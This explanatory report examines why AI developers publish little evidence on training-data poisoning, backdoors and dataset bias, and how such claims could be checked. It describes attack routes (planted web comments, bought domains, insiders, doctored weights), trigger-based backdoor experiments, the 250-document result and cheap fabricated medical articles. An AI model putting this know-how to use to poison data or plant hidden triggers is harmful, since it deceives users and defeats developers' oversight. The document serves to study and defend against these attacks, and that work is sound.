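# Why generative-model developers publish little evidence on data poisoning, hidden backdoors and dataset bias, and how their claims could be verified

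## What would have to be shown, and why testing a finished model cannot show it

Generative AI models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of examples and use them to produce material such as text, images and computer code. The companies behind the leading models publish a good deal about how well the models perform but much less about what went into them. They rarely publish evidence on whether anyone planted material in the training data to change the model's behaviour, whether the finished model contains hidden behaviour that only a secret input triggers, or whether the data lean heavily towards some subjects, languages or viewpoints. A survey of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reports that few developers disclose key details of their data sources.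 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, finds that some developers are highly transparent, but that public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed is limited.

How to interpret this silence depends on what evidence could exist, which depends on how developers build a model.

### How developers make a model, and where someone could tamper with it

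A language model is a generative model that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its response to any input. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six stages of development, which can be grouped into three: pretraining, fine-tuning and release.

In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the public web. The model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token a little more likely. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of good example answers and of judgements, made by people or programs, about which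 of several answers is better. At release, the developer adds filters and standing instructions, then either offers the model as an online service or publishes the weights for download, and usually updates the model later.

Anyone who can post on the web can try to get text into pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training set. The study found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies nearly all the documents in several open training sets. When the researchers inserted their own comments into copies of such pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that dataset builders use to remove junk. Together, these proportions give a rate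 of about 0.13%, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, one of those open sets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the final data, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software can manage. Graf and colleagues only simulated the posting, and on live sites moderators and login requirements would presumably lower the rate.

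An attacker can also tamper with training data through its suppliers. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. An employee of the developer can tamper with the data more easily, by adding material after the filters have run or by changing the filters.

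Fine-tuning data come mostly from private sources, so most outsiders cannot tamper with them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that an outsider can reach pretraining through the web, whereas poisoning a later stage takes access to some part of the training or deployment pipeline. But quite a few people have such access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations typically collect instruction data from crowd workers and open-source contributors, and that vetting the results is difficult. Souly and colleagues add that hostile actors could infiltrate outside contractors, although researchers have studied the practicality of this less. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry most about insiders, who can read the filtering code and design poisoned data to pass it. They also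 describe how outsiders could try to poison fine-tuning by coaxing a chatbot into bad answers and giving each one a "thumbs up", in the hope that the developer trains on the ratings. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's base model also inherits whatever is in it. According to NIST, researchers have found attacks in which a backdoor in the base model survives the company's fine-tuning.

Even after training ends, an intruder or a disloyal employee could replace the file containing the model's weights with a doctored copy. Attackers can also exploit routine compression. NIST cites work in which a model looked harmless at full precision but became harmful once someone applied a widely used method of storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Joint guidance from several countries' cyber agencies, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), lists software, infrastructure,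 hardware and outside services alongside data and models as components that may each have vulnerabilities. An examiner's findings about one set of weights therefore can't be applied to the set that customers use without evidence linking the two.

### Poisoning, backdoors, triggers and bias

*Data poisoning* means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. In a small-scale test, Graf and colleagues wrote question-and-answer pairs that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They mixed small amounts of this text into the pretraining data of models with up to 1.3 billion weights, then measured which company the models preferred in new sentences. The models' preferences shifted towards the favoured company. Fine-tuning on clean data removed much of the effect, and removed more of it in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in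 the smallest model and under 15% in the one with 709 million weights. The effect is not secret once the model is running, because any user who asks about the two companies may get the biased answer.

A *backdoor*, also called a trojan, is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. For example, a chatbot might compare the two carmakers fairly until a question contains the letters "cf", and from then on praise only one. Early attacks on language models used "cf" as a trigger (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*). Later ones used subtler signals, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, so a blocklist of strings cannot catch every trigger. A trigger does need to be rare, as NIST's definition specifies, because one that came up often in normal use would harm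 the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

*Dataset bias* is a skew in what the training data contain or leave out. It can arise without tampering. For example, if owners of one make of car write more online, the web might hold ten admiring posts about it for every one about its rival. The skew may not show in the model's answers, because fine-tuning can hide it. Fine-tuning also sometimes skews the answers of a model whose pretraining data were balanced.

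Evidence on one of these points therefore does not establish the others. Fendley and colleagues separate data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Either attack can plant a backdoor, so a clean dataset does not guarantee a model without one. A model without backdoors may still have learned from poisoned data, as the carmaker experiment shows. A dataset that no attacker has touched can still be badly unbalanced.

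### What an examiner gets to see

How much of this an outside examiner can check depends on their access. With *black-box access*, the examiner can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as any customer can. *White-box access* adds the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). *Inside access* also includes the training data, code, logs and staff.

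*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls most of what inside access covers "outside-the-box" access, because it concerns the circumstances around the model rather than the model itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that "white-box" access typically leaves out the training data. An examiner could have every weight of a model and still have no direct way to learn what share of its training text was in Swahili, or whether a contractor secretly added fifty strange examples.

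### Why a clean test is weak evidence

One published trigger is enough to show that a model has a backdoor, because others can enter it and see the behaviour. Ruling out backdoors requires an argument that covers every input nobody tried.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software when he observed that tests can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none remain. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that he allowed an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, where a tester can try them all. A language model is technically such a function, since it accepts prompts only up to some maximum length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, far too many to test.

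Testing every possible trigger takes less time than testing every possible prompt, but it quickly becomes impractical as triggers get longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token triggers. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take about 32 years. Packing a thousand candidates into each prompt would cut that to under two weeks, provided that the trigger still worked among the others. But an attacker could add a fourth token, which would multiply the list by 100,000 and lengthen even the packed search to more than 3,000 years. These estimates also assume that the trigger is a fixed string and that the tester recognises the bad behaviour on sight. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that introduces subtle security flaws only when the surrounding files look like the work of an American government contractor. A tester would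 have no list of candidates to work through for a trigger like that, and the flaws would pass for ordinary mistakes.

In most tests, evaluators run a large sample of realistic prompts and count the failures rather than search for triggers. Suppose they run 10,000 prompts and see no failures. If the true failure rate on prompts of that kind is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. Now suppose that a trigger appears by accident in one ordinary prompt in ten million and works every time. The sample has about one chance in a thousand of containing it, and the overall failure rate is some 3,000 times lower than the bound, so a model with a working backdoor can pass the test.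 Running 30 million prompts without a failure would lower the bound to one in ten million, but it still would not measure the risk from someone who knows the trigger and types it on purpose.

Casper and colleagues state that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly concludes that tests for dangerous capabilities can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum.

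Testing is still useful. NIST argues that it can close off many lines of attack and make a successful attack take more effort. Testing is also fairly good at finding a broad slant in a model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the easiest kind of subversion to catch, because it shows up consistently and an evaluator need only ask about sensitive topics repeatedly. Agreeing on what a neutral answer would look like is harder. But finding a slant doesn't show whether it came from lopsided data, poisoning or a deliberate choice in fine-tuning.

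White-box access improves an examiner's chance of finding a problem, because an examiner with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a given behaviour instead of guessing. However, the examiner has to know what behaviour to look for, and the technique is harder to apply to text than to images. Casper and colleagues hope that a thorough understanding of a model's internal computations could count as evidence that a failure is absent, but they call scaling up such analysis an open challenge, and formal proofs show that certain backdoors are undetectable. Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* that the state of a finished network does not in general support reliable statements about what happened during training.

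The remaining evidence is about how the model was made: what data went in, who could alter them, and whether the weights on offer are the ones training produced. Gathering it requires access inside the developer. Even with that access, proving that a developer trained on exactly the data it declared does not prove that the data were clean, as Berghoff stresses, and NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

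### Three ways to read a developer's silence

When ChatGPT was still new, SC Media's *The cybersecurity ChatGPT ‘black box’ problem* reported the writer Baldur Bjarnason's argument that attackers might already have poisoned the system. Users had no way of knowing, he complained, because OpenAI did not explain how it vetted its training data. The complaint is fair, but it assumes that OpenAI had an answer to give.

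A developer in this position may have the evidence and be withholding it, in which case a law, a court order or an inspector bound by a confidentiality agreement could bring it to light. Or the developer may never have gathered the evidence, because nobody counted the sources or looked for planted documents. An order to disclose would then produce very little, and only a duty to investigate would help. The remaining possibility is that no method can produce the evidence, however willing the developer is. A published assurance that the model contains no backdoors would then be about as informative as saying nothing.

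A company's silence about dataset bias is easier to interpret than its silence about backdoors. Sorting a corpus by language or source is laborious, but a large developer can do it, so silence about bias suggests that the company is withholding the figures or has not compiled them. With backdoors, even a developer with nothing to hide might have no conclusive evidence to publish.

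## GPT-4's missing dataset description and the reasons developers give for secrecy

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes results from more than thirty exams but only one sentence about the source of the pretraining data. OpenAI used publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from other companies. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding further details of how it built the dataset, along with the model's size, hardware and training method. OpenAI did not explain in that passage how describing the data would endanger anyone. It did say it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

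OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor to GPT-4. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) describes GPT-3's data as the largest clean subset of Common Crawl that OpenAI could use, plus some custom datasets. For GPT-4, the survey gives only estimates based on assumptions about the model's size and design. One set of assumptions implies about 28 trillion tokens of training text, and another implies about 2 trillion. Because the total is so uncertain, nobody outside OpenAI could calculate what share came from any one source.

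*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces a decline in OpenAI's documentation, from a full research paper for GPT-3 to a partial report for GPT-4 and then a mixture of safety documents, launch posts and web pages for the GPT-5 series. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available three weeks before releasing its model card, a short document on how the company built and tested the model. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

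### How common the silence is

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the most systematic measurement of what companies make public about their main models. This third edition of the index scores companies on 100 criteria worth one point each: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven filled in reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two team members scored each answer independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and every company could contest its score.

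The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from changes in the test, since 55 criteria were new, only nine carried over unchanged, and the team had made some of the others stricter. The mix of companies had also changed. But seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, and some had stopped publishing facts they used to publish. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said in 2024 that its training corpus held 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025.

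IBM came first with 95, the highest score in any edition. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The researchers compiled the reports on xAI and Midjourney themselves, which probably lowered their scores. Companies that filled in their own reports scored about twice as high on average, partly because they disclosed information that was not otherwise public.

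Training data was one of the subjects companies were most secretive about. On average, they earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data, but only 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for describing properties. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published as part of the index, covers OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to 15 of the 20 questions about data, without giving a reason. It earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can block it.

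Developers that publish a model's weights are not necessarily open about its data. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights, but all three finished in the bottom half of the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

The index records whether a company has made a statement but does not test whether the statement is true. None of the 100 definitions mentions poisoning or backdoors, so a company could earn full marks without looking for either.

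The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out studies for Congress, has not learned much more. It interviewed several leading developers that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that these companies disclosed no detailed information about their datasets beyond the high-level descriptions in documents such as model cards. Developers say their training data are proprietary, and GAO concluded that it could not evaluate how well they curate those data without knowing more about the process. GAO relied on interviews and published documents, so its finding covers only what companies volunteer, and an inspector with legal powers might obtain more.

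Company leaders still say they favour openness. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI promising in September 2026 to be "extremely transparent" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic writing that the public "deserves to know what is going on". She points out that such promises are easy to put off.

### What developers do publish

Developers publish some relevant evidence, but their evidence on bias mostly concerns the model's outputs. IBM, for example, reports a score of 0.85 for discrimination on a test of harmful answers, where higher is better. Wan and colleagues found that four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results at launch.

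Figures on bias in the datasets themselves are much rarer. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that a company can provide them. IBM estimates that 80% of the non-code documents behind its Granite models are in English, 2.3% in French and 0.19% in Arabic. It could not identify the language of 6.9%, a larger share than any language except English. Finance and business account for 40% of the documents. The collection therefore leans towards English and commerce, but IBM calculated these shares before deciding how heavily to sample each source, so they may differ from the shares in the data used to train the models.

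In its July 2026 data summary for the Gemini 3 family, Google (2026) describes the text only in general terms, as including software code and public web documents from sectors such as education and law. The form expresses the amount of text in bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. In its summary for another model, Gemma 4, Google describes the languages as "representative of the internet in general".

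Most developers also describe their filters. OpenAI says that it filters data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to help keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors. Google says that it removes duplicates and filters for safety and quality. IBM explains its procedure in enough detail for others to copy much of it, including a rule that discards documents in which more than 90% of the lines are bullet points. These filters might catch some poisoned text by accident, but a planted document that reads like an ordinary web page would probably pass them.

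Some developers look for hidden behaviour. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes searching for hidden goals and systematic deception, and says it found no significant signs of either. Few companies publish audits like this. But Anthropic was mainly looking for goals the model might have picked up in training, and a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase could have stayed dormant throughout the search. Eight of the 13 companies in the index also describe how they protect their weights from theft. Some of these measures would presumably also make it harder for an intruder to replace the weights with a doctored copy.

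Neither IBM nor OpenAI mentions poisoning or backdoors in its answers about data. IBM does have one safeguard against one kind of poisoning. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, supplies a list of foreign state-backed disinformation sites that researchers can check when they collect new web data. Such a list could keep out propaganda from known sites, but it would miss a comment an attacker posted on a respectable site.

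### Competition, and the example of IBM

In 2023, the first reason OpenAI gave for secrecy was competition, and other developers have since given the same reason. For 27 of the index's 100 criteria, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". xAI sued California, arguing that a disclosure law would expose its trade secrets.

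IBM's figures suggest that the concern about competitors is genuine. The company estimates that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion weights cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and only $2 million for the final pretraining run. It spent 37% of its computing budget on working out the data mixture, more than on any other activity. A rival that could read the resulting recipe would avoid much of that expense.

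Yet IBM answered every question about its data. It named its five largest public sources and its four licensed ones, and published its method for filtering Common Crawl. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell to businesses, came second and third in the index with scores of 72 and 66. So a commercial developer can be open about its data and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' choices explain much of the variation in scores.

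OpenAI or Anthropic would have more to lose than IBM did by doing the same. IBM's largest sources included well-known public datasets, it bought no new human-written examples, and it does not train on its customers' prompts. Its model was also small and cheap by the standards of the leading laboratories. And IBM's customers are businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model and may pay for reassurance. IBM appeals to this in its advertising, which contrasts Granite with models "trained on pirated data". But Amazon also sells to businesses and scored 39, so having business customers does not guarantee openness.

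The competitive argument is most convincing as a reason to withhold detailed recipes. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the percentage of text in each language, and a weaker one still for not saying whether anyone has searched the data for poisoning. It is also a weak reason not to show the data to an examiner who is bound to secrecy.

### Copyright, privacy and contracts

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage developers from describing their training data, a motive companies have less reason to state openly. A developer that publishes a list of its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence against it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that authors had brought over pirated books.

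The settlement can't explain OpenAI's silence in 2023, which came first, but it shows what a developer might have feared. Copyright is probably the most persuasive explanation for secrecy about books and websites. It is a poor justification, though, because the secrecy hides possible wrongdoing from the people it may have harmed. Copyright also doesn't explain why companies withhold a table of languages, which would identify no copyright owner.

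Privacy is a better argument for keeping the data themselves confidential. GAO notes that training sets may contain names, addresses and other personal details, and cites an expert who says that some of these are hard to remove. Identification numbers, for example, are harder to find automatically than email addresses. Publishing a whole corpus could therefore expose people who never agreed to be in it. But developers can meet the index's criteria without publishing the corpus, by disclosing such things as the names of the five largest sources and the total number of tokens, which reveal nothing about any individual.

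Contracts with data suppliers can also impose secrecy. IBM says that its agreement with one supplier, Webhose, forbids it to disclose what it pays. IBM still named Webhose, and it received the point on the index for explaining the restriction. Licences also prevent IBM from distributing some of its data, although it gave an outside auditor, Schellman, direct access as part of a certification. Other developers may have signed stricter agreements, but they could disclose that, as IBM did. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to name its licensed sources, even though the press has widely reported such deals.

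### Secrecy as a defence against poisoning

In its answers about Gemini 2.5 in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google argues that detailed reporting about training data can "facilitate data poisoning" and attacks on privacy. It gives this or a similar reason for not answering several questions, including which public datasets it used and whether any outside party has access to its data.

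This is partly true, since an attacker who wants to buy up expired domains has to know which lists of web addresses developers use. But attackers often don't need developers to disclose their sources. They can assume that most developers use Common Crawl, and the researchers who simulated posting poisoned comments needed to know little more than that. The writer Baldur Bjarnason made a similar point on his website, softwarecrisis.dev, in 2023, noting that many published attacks work without inside knowledge of the system. For lists of web addresses, GAO describes a remedy that does not depend on secrecy, in which the publisher includes a mechanism that lets anyone who downloads the material verify it.

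Once a model is trained, nobody can poison its pretraining data, so describing the data endangers only later models that reuse the same sources. A developer could reduce this risk by reporting on sources after it stops collecting from them. Some of what Google withholds, such as the name of an independent auditor, would hardly help an attacker decide where to plant a document. When asked about the size and languages of its data, Google replied that it does not disclose them and gave no security reason.

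If poisoning is serious enough to justify secrecy, customers have more reason to ask what Google does about it. In its answers on data, Google mentions poisoning only as a reason to withhold information. It says its filtering includes "security criteria" but doesn't explain them.

### Having no result worth publishing

A developer may also be silent because it has nothing useful to report. Companies don't give this reason, but it fits the fact that they do publish findings when they can search the data for a problem. While testing GPT-4, for example, OpenAI checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data, which would have inflated the model's scores. It found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test problems, had been included by mistake, and left that benchmark out of its results.

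The episode shows that unwanted material can enter a leading developer's training data unnoticed, and that the developer can find it if it knows what to look for. OpenAI could search for the benchmark questions because it had them, but someone looking for poison usually has no such list. After a fruitless search, a developer could honestly report only that it had looked for certain known patterns and not found them, and this might embarrass it if an attack came to light later. Even the benchmark checks have become less informative, since Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

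Lists of sources would not fill this gap. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing a dataset's contents leaves hidden the practices, standards and rationales that shaped it. IBM's list of sources, for instance, does not show whether anyone checked those sources for planted documents.

### What a buyer can infer from silence

Bjarnason thought customers should draw a harsh conclusion from this secrecy. He based his argument on "The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof about used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000, and half are defective and worth $5,000. Sellers know which cars are sound but buyers don't, so buyers offer no more than the average value, $7,500. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price. Buyers then realise that only defective cars remain on sale, and the price falls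 to $5,000.

Bjarnason argued that AI models resemble these cars, with poisoning as the hidden defect. It also worried him that OpenAI had until recently been fine-tuning its models on users' prompts. He wrote that the only rational response was to price OpenAI's products as if they were defective.

An important flaw in the comparison is that Akerlof's sellers know whether their cars are sound, while AI developers may not know whether their models are. Bjarnason also cites an argument that filtering out such attacks is mathematically impossible, and he suspects that all the models are defective. If he is right, no developer knows that its own model is clean, and there are no honest sellers for secrecy to drive out. Buyers also haven't behaved as he recommended. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years. This suggests that few customers consider hidden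 poisoning when they choose a model, though it doesn't show that the models are safe.

Later economists asked why the owner of a good car wouldn't just prove that it was good. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that when sellers can prove quality, buyers can take silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay the average quality they expect. If every seller is silent, buyers pay 50, so any seller whose quality is above 50 gains by publishing proof. Buyers then work out that the remaining silent sellers lie between 0 and 50 and offer them 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst sellers have any reason to stay silent.

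The result holds only if buyers know that sellers have the evidence, publishing costs little, and buyers can check the evidence or rely on the law to punish lies. In 1985 Ronald Dye examined what happens when some sellers have no evidence and buyers cannot tell which ones. If three quarters of the sellers in the example have proof of their quality, the process stops at about 33. Sellers with proof of a quality below 33 make up a quarter of the market, and they can hide among the quarter who have no proof. The first group averages about 17 and the second 50, so buyers pay silent sellers about 33. If a fraction *q* of sellers have proof, buyers pay silent sellers 100 × (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*. When only one seller in ten has proof, this is about 49, just below the 50 that buyers would pay if they knew nothing.

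If a developer withholds the mix of languages in its data, buyers have reason to suspect a skew, because the usual excuses for withholding it are weak. Silence about sources is harder to interpret, because even a developer with a carefully chosen collection might fear a lawsuit. Buyers can learn almost nothing from silence about backdoors, which is closer to the one-in-ten case.

Dye assumed that chance determines whether a seller has evidence, but a developer can choose not to look for it. A developer has little commercial reason to search for poisoning if customers don't ask about it. If it found a planted document, it would have to disclose or conceal the bad news, and customers could not check a claim that it had found nothing.

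## The 250-document experiment: why inspecting training data does not clear it

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published strong evidence that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed some percentage, such as 0.1%, which would make large models fairly safe because few attackers could write a thousandth of a web-sized collection. A developer searching its training data for poison might instead be looking for a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions.

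### The same 250 documents in models of four sizes

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the smallest dataset held 6 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents three times, for 72 models in total.

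The backdoor was harmless by design. It was meant to make the model produce nonsense when a prompt contained the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns to predict such documents learns that gibberish follows the trigger. Anthropic says the team chose nonsense partly because it can be measured during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that inserts flaws into code, for example, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

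The team measured how nonsensical the output was by its *perplexity*, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. If the tokens have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>). A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing evenly among 50 tokens at every step. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Text was already visibly degraded when the trigger raised perplexity by 50.

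With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while text produced without the trigger stayed coherent. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest. A likely reason is that hardly any clean document contains the trigger, so more clean text does little to weaken the model's learned response to it.

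The researchers checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies saved partway through training. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the new data, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made them somewhat less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

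### Fine-tuning, and whether the backdoor lasts

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The researchers also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In a curve fitted to these results, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same data.

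Further training weakened these backdoors. Training on clean text slowly weakened the one in Pythia, and training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. When the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers, the trigger's success rate fell sharply, and it was below 30% after 100 examples. Similar training brought Pythia's rate almost to zero. But the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A developer's ordinary safety training would probably include the right examples for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but it might include none for one that plants a subtle flaw in one company's software.

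Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted text to a finished assistant that still has the backdoor. They did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, and they don't know whether complicated behaviour takes more documents. According to Anthropic, earlier work found that backdoors affecting code or safety refusals were harder to plant than ones that produce nonsense. Still, the experiment removes the main reason to think that size protects a large model. Larger datasets may even help attackers, since they draw on more places where someone could plant 250 documents.

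Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. That helps little if the defender cannot find the poisoned documents.

### How many documents an auditor would have to read

Suppose an outside auditor has full access to the data behind the largest model. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, the 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The chance that *n* randomly chosen documents are all clean is (1 − 250/260,000,000)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the auditor must read about 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. At three minutes each, reading them would take nearly 80 years of full-time work.

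A large company could pay for this, but the cost rises with the size of the dataset. For *N* documents of which *k* are poisoned, the auditor needs to sample roughly 3*N*/*k* of them. If the attacker still needs only 250 documents, the auditor of a dataset ten times larger has to read ten times as much. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. On the same assumptions, auditing that dataset would mean reading about 180 million documents.

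A cheaper audit rules out very little. If the auditor reads 10,000 of the 260 million documents and finds none poisoned, the 95% upper confidence limit is still about 78,000 poisoned documents, more than 300 times as many as the attack needed.

A program could read all 260 million documents. If it caught 90% of the 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would flag about 260,000 documents, of which 225 would be poisoned. A person checking the results would have to go through more than a thousand harmless documents for each poisoned one.

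Fine-tuning sets are small enough to audit by sampling. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, an auditor who reads about 580 has a 95% chance of drawing at least one, but must also recognise it. An auditor who recognises only one poisoned example in ten has to read about ten times as many for the same chance of finding one, and an auditor who recognises none will find nothing even by reading the entire set. The nonsense documents in the October 2025 experiment would have been easy to spot, and a filter for garbled text would probably have removed most of them. Other experiments have used poison that looks like ordinary text.

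### Medical articles that only a specialist would question

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open training set. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write false medical articles that read like real research, then trained their own models on data containing them. The paper's supplement shows that these were new models with 1.3 billion or 4 billion weights. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team's leader works, wrongly gives the impression in its account of the study that the team poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.

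In one test, the team replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. According to the paper's figures, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, the attack used 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and it increased harmful content by 4.8%. The effect was modest, with just over 7% of the poisoned model's answers containing incorrect information, according to TechSpot. But the compromised models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

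This attack used no trigger, and the false articles had to compete with accurate ones on the same subjects. This may be why the researchers' estimate for a larger model rises in proportion to its data. They calculated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The 250-document result should not be applied to every kind of poisoning, because changing what a model says about a widely discussed subject may well take more text as the dataset grows.

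An auditor without medical training could read one of these articles and see nothing wrong, and automated filters may do no better. Alber and colleagues suspect that many safeguards depend too heavily on "red flag" cues such as blacklisted words, while harmful medical text can be polite and technical. They had little trouble getting GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the articles despite its safeguards.

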